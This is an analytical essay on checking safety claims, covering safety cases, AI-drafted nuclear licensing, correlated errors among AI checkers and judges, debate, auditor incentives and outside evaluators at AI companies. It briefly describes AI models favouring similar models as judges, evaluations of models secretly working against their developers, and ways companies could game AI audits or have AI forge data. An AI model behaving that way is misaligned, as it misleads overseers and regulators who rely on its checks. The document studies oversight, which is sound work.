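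Test results can support stronger safety claims when there is already good evidence that a system is safe. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem on the assumption that developers have some grounds for confidence before the cars drive. This is more realistic, since developers know something about a car before they put it on the road. But strong claims remained hard to prove, and the confidence justified after the driving depended heavily on the confidence justified beforehand.

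The most promising approach is probably to design the system so that no part needs extreme reliability. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers have to design a system from the start to be simple enough to analyse, with few interacting parts. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to add a separate mechanism, preferably one that worked differently.

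By the rule of three, supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. At a minute per test, that is about three weeks on one machine. Cheap labour helps here because AI can prepare 30,000 realistic emergencies and check the responses. A small shutdown program, separate from the main system, is also a good candidate for a machine-checked proof. Engineers still have to show that a single event, such as a flood, won't disable both, which requires knowing where the cables run and how high the water can get.

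### The safety case

A safety case organises this evidence to support a decision. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It starts from a claim about the whole system, such as that a reactor's shutdown system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, then breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
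|---|---|---|
| The software worked in 30,000 tests | Test records | The program that judged the tests overlooked failures |
| The tests resemble real emergencies | Records from this and similar plants | The plants have had few emergencies |
| The plant runs the software that the engineers tested | Digital fingerprints of both copies | Someone has installed an update |
| The sensors give correct readings | Yearly inspections | A sensor corrodes between inspections |

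Safety engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. An AI system could examine the test records and compare the fingerprints in minutes. It could also read every plant's records, but it couldn't provide data on emergencies that never happened. Someone also has to inspect the sensors in person.

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a version of its software is ready to drive without a human, and later uses crash figures to test that process. This is sensible because the company can't wait for data on deaths before each release. But unless outsiders also examine the safety case, the decision rests on the company's argument about its own product.

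### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a very hot air duct. Design changes from decades before had created the danger.

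BAE Systems drew up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case should have been the best opportunity to find the danger, but it didn't identify it. Haddon-Cave called its production "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". BAE presented the work as finished without making clear to the ministry that it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

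More labour would have helped with the unfinished hazards. An AI system could also have compared the fleet's record of fuel leaks with drawings of the hot ducts, which might have prompted the right question. But Haddon-Cave found a deeper problem. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork documenting what they already believed. Those years of flying were weak evidence for that belief. If the fleet had flown 400,000 hours without such a fire, an invented but plausible figure, then by the rule of three its record would still have been compatible with one fire every 130,000 hours.

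Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and written by the people who operate the aircraft. He also suggested calling them "risk cases", so that the writers would look for dangers instead of reasons for approval. But now that text is cheap to produce, an organisation that cares more about having a safety case than about finding out whether its system is safe can produce a much longer one.

### AI in nuclear licensing

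Nuclear regulators require extensive documentation of this kind before anyone may build or run a reactor. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced that it was working with Microsoft on an AI tool to draft the engineering and safety reports for permits and licences. The tool assembles existing material into a draft, which people then check and correct.

In 2026, the US Department of Energy reported a trial in which software from the start-up Everstar converted an existing safety analysis into about 200 pages of a licence application in one day. The department said this would normally take a team four to six weeks. The software saved time on rewriting the analysis for another regulator. But engineers had already done the analysis itself, so the trial doesn't show that establishing whether a reactor is safe now takes less labour. The one-day figure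 also doesn't seem to include the time needed to read the 200 pages carefully.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that licensing is a process and not a set of documents. Engineers discover how a plant could fail while they work out what to write, and a company that automates the writing may lose some of that thinking. She also worries that a tired reviewer could easily miss small errors in fluent text, and such errors can matter a great deal in a reactor.

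The objection is much stronger for some documents than for others. Copying a pump's specifications into a new format teaches an engineer almost nothing, and people make mistakes at it too. But an engineer who tries to explain in writing why two pumps can't fail together may discover that they can. Saving time on the paperwork would improve safety if engineers spent the extra weeks on questions like that, but a developer racing to build a reactor may prefer to submit the application five weeks earlier.

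### AI as author and critic

Researchers have also tested whether language models can write the safety argument itself. *Prompting GPT-4 to Support Automatic Safety Case Generation* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's safety cases with human-written ones for an X-ray machine and for a car component that recognises tyre noise. The model's arguments were moderately accurate and often close in meaning to the human versions. GPT-4 is now very old, and current models would surely do better. But similarity to an existing safety case is a weak test, because a model could score full marks by reproducing a flawed one, such as the Nimrod safety case.

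Using AI to attack a safety case avoids part of this problem. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar and colleagues asked language models for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false, for two safety cases. One was for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own particle beam, and the other was for small drones. The models found defeaters that experts had already listed, as well as plausible new ones.

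An unreliable assistant seems better suited to raising objections ("defeaters") to a safety case than to writing the case, because an objection can be useful without being right, as long as an engineer can dismiss a bad one quickly. Engineers can answer some objections quickly from the drawings, but others require a physical test. If the assistant suggests that vibration might loosen a drone's battery connector, for example, someone has to test the drone on a vibrating table. The experiment can't show how many defeaters both the experts and the models overlooked, since nobody has a complete list for a real system.

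## Using many AI checkers, and why their errors overlap

An engineer who has asked one AI system for objections to a safety case can ask four more for a few dollars. The extra four add less if they make the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose each of five checkers misses 20% of faults, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all five miss a given fault is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Now suppose that 5% of faults are invisible to all five, perhaps because they all learned the same wrong rule from the same textbooks. Each checker still misses 20% overall, so it must miss about 15.8% of the remaining faults. Together, n checkers then miss

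0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158ⁿ

| Number of checkers | Faults all of them miss, unrelated errors | Faults all of them miss, 5% invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

With the blind spot, the second checker still removes almost two-thirds of the misses, but all the checkers after the third together lower the miss rate by less than half a percentage point. A bigger budget therefore helps up to the third checker, but spending more on further copies of the same checkers catches almost no more errors.

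The table's figures also hold only if somebody follows up every alarm, even when just one checker raises it. If each checker wrongly flags 1% of sound items, and these errors are unrelated too, at least one of the five will flag 4.9% of sound items. For the wholesaler's million sales records, that is about 49,000 false alarms. Acting only when a majority of the five raise an alarm would reduce the false alarms to about ten, but it would miss 5.8% of faults even if no fault is invisible to all five.

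### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers hoped to use repetition long before AI. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on each result.

The classic test of this idea is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

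Six of the program versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

The shared failures involved versions from both universities, so the students hadn't copied from each other. They had trouble with the same parts of the problem. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is zero if that point is at an end of the line and 180 degrees if it is between the other two, and more than one student forgot the second case.

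Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment measured casual classroom work and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, whether or not the faults look alike, and that the six-program study hadn't tested for this. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, faults in different parts of two programs had sometimes caused failures on the same input. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used a process close to the one their critics recommended and found that failures weren't independent.

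That seems to settle whether the failures were independent, but not whether voting is worth the money. Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the 1986 data that a vote among three versions fails 19 times less often than a single version. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600 times, going by the published failure counts. In the NASA data, the improvement ranged from about 2 times to 64 times, depending on which sensor failures the researchers simulated. Their 2001 review, *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded that diversity clearly brings some improvement, but that nobody could agree on how much.

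### The same experiment with AI programmers

N-version programming never spread far beyond safety-critical systems, partly because of its cost, which AI has largely removed. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write programs from the 1986 specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests.

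At least two programs failed on each of 429 tests, compared with the 115 tests expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Each program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

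Voting still cut failures about threefold, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. Voting among the students' programs gave a nineteenfold improvement, but the comparison is rough because one bad program accounted for more than half of all the agents' failures, and voting is very good at overruling a program like that. Voting doesn't help when two of the three programs share the mistake about circles. The worst trios failed 419 times, about as often as a typical faulty program on its own.

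Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model.

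### How alike the models' mistakes are

These experiments test AI as a programmer, but models' errors also seem to overlap when they act as judges or answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

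Errors overlapped more among models from the same company. They also overlapped more among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model that marks another's work therefore accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrates weaker models. It also rejects correct answers to questions that it gets wrong, so it underrates stronger ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that two good models will agree often simply because both are usually right. In its simplest form, their measure is

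similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity score is 0.5, halfway between chance and full agreement. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that similarity rose with accuracy. They also had nine models mark other models' answers. All nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%.

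Part of the overlap may come from errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that gets it right will seem to make the same mistake, and this will happen most often to good models. Both studies also used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old.

Later results look much the same. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. If φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, n judges are worth about

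n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2, and no number of similar judges could get beyond 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best member on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, where independent judges would have all been wrong on fewer than one in a thousand. However, "wrong" here meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and some of the questions were ambiguous enough to divide the people as well.

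Models' errors also overlap in law, where answers are firmer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several of the 15 models it tested got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the difficulty was telling which model to believe.

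*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 frontier models and finds some open-ended problems in mathematics and code that every model got wrong, so no way of choosing among their answers could have helped. This happened several times more often than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. It almost never happened on multiple-choice questions, presumably because at least one model picks the right option by luck. A checker looking for an unknown fault doesn't get a list of options, so the open-ended results are probably the better guide.

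The overlap is larger still in forecasting, where feedback takes a long time to arrive. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors.

### Whether AI checking AI creates false confidence

Catalini and colleagues warn about false confidence, and they are right to when the confidence comes from counting votes. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and right on 91% of those. Someone who treated the judges as independent would have expected accuracy above 99.9%.

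But a check can be worth much less than it seems and still be worth having. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge true and false statements, and used a standard formula to separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of overlap. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then together they miss

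p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For two checkers that each miss 20%, the share that both miss is 4% + 16% × ρ. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the models' written answers, which gives 8%. That is twice the 4% expected if the checkers were independent, but the second checker still catches more than half of what the first one misses, and it would catch none of it only if ρ were 1.

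False confidence in the checkers does harm when people act on it. Suppose a company's work contains 1,000 faults a year, and five AI checkers with a shared 5% blind spot reduce this to about 50. If the company believes that fewer than one is left, it may decide it can safely produce 20 times as much. It will then release about 1,000 undetected faults a year, as many as before it had any checkers. Dismissing its human reviewers because of the same belief would also be a mistake if they had been finding some of the 50. Catalini and colleagues are therefore right about the danger, but it comes from overestimating the checkers, and a company that knows they have a 5% blind spot can avoid it.

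### What makes errors differ

Gorbett and colleagues found that using a second checker from a different company helps less than one would hope. They tested pairs of models with two methods of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A model from another family may make different mistakes but also more of them. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is much better than choosing by company.

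Choosing models by measured differences works somewhat better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models chosen for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. On the hardest test, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but left 5.5 more unanswered. This is often worthwhile for a checker, because a person can review the unanswered questions.

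Changing the method can help even when the model stays the same. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that a set of specialised instructions for checking proofs brought some small models close to the level of frontier models. The small models were apparently able to find many of the errors but needed better instructions to do so. Blind spots of this kind can be removed at little cost.

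Using different evidence is probably the best way to reduce overlapping errors. Five AI systems reading Wirecard's files would all have seen the same forged bank documents, so one reply from a bank was more useful than all five. In software, running a program to see whether it crashes or using a proof checker similarly gives a result that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

Planted faults can show how large the blind spot is. Suppose a company hides 200 known faults in its code and all five checkers miss the same ten. The joint miss rate is then about 5%, and very likely between 2% and 9%. Multiplying the checkers' individual miss rates would have predicted no such misses. But somebody has to think of the faults to plant, and if an AI model does it, they will be the kinds of fault that similar models find. Old faults revealed by accidents or customers' complaints are a better test, provided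 that the models' training data didn't describe them.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model, in separate questions, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do so, they share an error. Checking the models' written answers for such contradictions caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test. The method misses errors when a model's wrong answers are consistent with each other, as when it says that 61 is larger than 72 and denies that it is smaller.

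Debate is meant to produce useful disagreement between AI systems when the judge knows less than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known technologies. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it, a real gain but not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used code and logic puzzles, and let a critic agree or disagree with a proposed answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, it was better than the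 judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested its claims before accepting them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single critique may be enough. Carro and colleagues assigned the true answer to one of the debaters, so somebody always argued for it, but in practice neither system will point out a fault that both have missed.

### The person who signs off

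Many organisations have a person approve the AI's work at the end, but that person usually hears from only one side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to "consultancy", which researchers use as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people in this position were correct 51% of the time before the consultancy and 49% after it.

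People also check less carefully when a machine is usually right. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor the instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded to 97% of the events they were supposed to notice. Students with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to report, although the instruments still showed them.

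Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a set of mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to about 46%. AI judges can have a similar weakness. In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues' critic didn't help, the judge checked far fewer claims for itself after seeing the critic's output.

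The errors of a human reviewer and an AI checker can also come to overlap as the reviewer uses it. A reviewer who reads everything carefully makes mistakes largely unrelated to the checker's, but once they begin to trust it, they tend to miss what it misses.

Suppose a careful reviewer working alone misses 20% of faults. An AI system that misses 10% now checks the work first. If the reviewer stays careful and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 2%. If the reviewer relaxes and misses 60% of whatever the AI overlooks, together they miss 6%, which is still much better than the careful reviewer alone. But if the AI misses 40%, it and the relaxed reviewer together miss 24%, which is worse than having no AI at all. Relaxing does the most damage when an AI is good enough for people to trust but still misses a lot.

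A company can ask reviewers to reach their own verdict before they see the machine's. This keeps the reviewers' errors separate from the machine's, but the company has to pay for a full human review of every change. Planting faults is cheaper. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, partly to keep the screeners alert and partly to measure how many they miss. A company could do the same with AI-written code. If one change in 2,000 contains a real fault that the machine missed, a reviewer may go months without finding anything and will stop looking. If the company also plants a fault in every fiftieth change, those 2,000 changes will contain about 40 more faults, and the company can count how many the reviewer catches, though it must then remove all 40.

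## Who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and who is liable

A company that plants faults to test its reviewers wants to know how good they are, but a factory that has to buy a pollution audit mostly wants a report showing that it obeys the law. Cheaper labour doesn't change that. If the factory also picks the auditor, it can pick one who will write that report.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

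Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit in three seasons, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and have a laboratory analyse the samples. The penalties looked severe. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and the regulator could cut off the water and electricity of a factory that filed no report.

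Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the readings, since a proper audit would have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory. The reported readings clustered just below the legal limit, presumably because very low readings would have attracted more attention.

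Working with the regulator, the economists ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories and changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.
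- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut such false reports by 80%. Relative to the back-checks, auditors under the new rules reported pollution 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than auditors under the old rules. The factories' actual pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories reduced their pollution the most, as one would expect, since the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them.

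Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and comparing each firm with itself gave a similar result. These firms reported more accurately when somebody other than the factory chose and paid them, so the problem wasn't a shortage of skilled or honest people.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, and without back-checks an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

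### Cheaper audits and cheaper false reports

Duflo and colleagues estimated that travel, sampling and laboratory work add about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit. If the paperwork costs another 14,000, an honest audit costs 40,000 rupees and an invented one costs 14,000. If AI makes the paperwork 100 times cheaper, the honest audit still costs 26,140 rupees, but the invented one costs only 140. The factory still saves 26,000 rupees by choosing the false report. It may also get a better forgery, since an AI system can invent readings that don't cluster suspiciously below the limit.

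When all the evidence is digital, an honest audit becomes nearly as cheap as a false one, but a company can also afford to buy several audits and submit only the most favourable report. Suppose an AI auditor wrongly passes a faulty product 20% of the time. A company that hires ten such auditors will get at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, if their errors are unrelated. Overlapping errors would lower that figure, though the company could also keep rewording its instructions until an auditor passed the product. Few companies could have paid for ten human audits. A regulator can prevent this by choosing the auditor itself, or by making companies register every audit before it starts.

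Cheap labour helps much more with back-checks. An audit team in Gujarat may take on up to 15 factories a year. If each factory has a 20% chance of a back-check, a team that invents all its readings has only a 3.5% chance of escaping every back-check (0.8¹⁵). If each factory has a 5% chance, the team's chance of escaping rises to 46%. Back-checking a chimney takes an engineer on site, but where the auditor worked from digital records, an AI system can repeat the audit cheaply enough for the regulator to back-check every such audit. AI could also search every pollution report for odd patterns and suggest which factories the engineers should visit. Some visits should remain random, so that auditors can't learn which patterns to avoid.

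Somebody still has to act on the audit results. Gujarat's regulator hardly looked at the audits because it assumed they were inaccurate. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed them up, but they failed.

### An inspector that can forget

Even an auditor with good incentives to tell the truth needs to see the evidence, and the people who hold it may have good reasons to refuse. A company may fear that an inspector will later work for a competitor. A state that lets foreign inspectors examine a nuclear warhead may reveal its design. To prevent this, arms-control engineers have developed "information barriers", instruments that measure a warhead's radiation but show the inspector only a red or green light. These work when everyone knows in advance exactly what to measure, but nobody can build such a simple instrument to read a company's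 code and emails.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose using an AI model instead. One of their examples is a regulator who wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely, without learning anything else about the business. The inspection would go roughly like this:

1. The regulator and the business agree on a model, the exact wording of the question and the permitted answers, in this case "yes" and "no".
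2. They install the model on an isolated machine where neither of them can alter it.
3. The model reads the business's code and database but can't change them.
4. The machine releases one of the permitted answers and blocks everything else.
5. The operator resets the machine, which erases whatever the model has read.

Human inspectors can sign a confidentiality agreement, but they will still remember what they saw, and paying them less would not change that. An AI inspector can be erased after the inspection, so confidential inspection by AI could make some things verifiable for the first time.

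Cryptographers have methods that let two people find out who is richer without revealing how much either owns, and they can prove mathematically that these methods keep the secret. But the methods only work for questions written as exact calculations, and nobody knows how to write "does this system put customers at risk?" that way. Shumailov and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee so that they can ask such questions in ordinary language.

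An answer chosen from N options reveals at most log₂ N bits of information, so a yes or no reveals at most one bit. A regulator who can keep asking can learn much more. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), enough to work out the exact size of a secret order of up to a million chips. The two sides therefore also have to agree on how many questions the regulator may ask.

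They have to trust several other things:

| What has to be true | Who is harmed if it isn't |
|---|---|
| The files are genuine and complete | The inspecting side |
| The machine runs the agreed model, with no hidden instructions | Either side |
| The model is able to answer the question and hard to deceive | Either side |
| Only the agreed answer leaves the machine | The inspected side |
| The reset erases everything | The inspected side |

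Some processors already have sealed areas, called trusted execution environments, which can prove to an outsider what software they are running. But according to Shumailov and colleagues, the Nvidia AI chips of the time, the H100 and H200, couldn't guarantee that data in memory stayed confidential or that none of it remained afterwards, so operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off between inspections. Secrets can also leak through the time a calculation takes or the power it uses. As a thought experiment, the paper describes a model built into its own chip, which the two sides X-ray to compare with the blueprints and then run inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

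Deception is a harder problem. Both sides generally need a model with public weights to confirm which model is running, but the business can then practise on its own copy, rewriting its files until the model gives the answer it wants. Choosing at random among several agreed models on the day of the audit would make this more difficult.

The business could also hand over false files. Isolation makes this worse because the model can't contact a bank to confirm that an account exists, which is the check that exposed Wirecard. The method protects secrets, but the inspecting side needs another way to confirm that the files describe the real business.

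False alarms are a problem too, and if few companies break the rule, most of the model's accusations may be false, as with the alarms about the wholesaler's sales records. The operator can safely show an accused company the model's full reasoning, since the secrets in it are the company's own. But to clear its name, the company may have to open its files to a human inspector, which is what it wanted to avoid.

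The objection that models aren't capable enough is much weaker than it used to be. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether a colouring of a network gave neighbouring points different colours, and it was right only 35% of the time. But it was more often able to write a correct program to do the check, and current models are far better.

States could use the same idea to check an agreement on AI without revealing how they train their models, though nobody seems to have tried this yet. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked at verification more broadly and described six largely independent ways for states to check each other, including security features inside AI chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. They concluded that many of the technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.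 Hardware would probably cause the most mistrust, since each state would suspect a sealed machine made by the other.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies already face the conflict between secrecy and inspection, and for now they are handling it with human inspectors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to the safety of its models, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. In October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR. The team's six members get company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

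OpenAI followed in November with four groups, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls "embedded assessors". They are Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave; Goodfire, which examines models' inner workings; and METR. Between them they are to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

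Apollo Research has published some of its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has published some of its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
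| Access | Employee-like | Limited, with pre-approved employees to talk to | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected its conclusions | The conditions and limits of its work | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

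The last row may be the most valuable to readers, who could easily mistake a report with undisclosed gaps for a complete one. Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside the company's management will see the findings withheld from the public.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees, who could tell them what they are missing. OpenAI replied, as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for such work exist yet and that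 assessors can ask to speak to more employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might now be unable to reach a definite finding. Cheaper labour could help Apollo read more transcripts, but only those OpenAI lets it see.

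METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from August to October, shows what an auditor can achieve with broader access. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR needed mostly to analyse data, so METR was already using cheap AI labour for part of the audit.

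METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. The public version said AI had sped up Anthropic's research "not yet by a factor of 2", but, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version described it as plausible that the overall figure was above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could hardly have established that.

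METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. Readers can't tell whether that is true of each redacted passage, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. METR's independence therefore matters more than it would if readers could see the evidence.

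*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially, and METR took no payment for the assessment.

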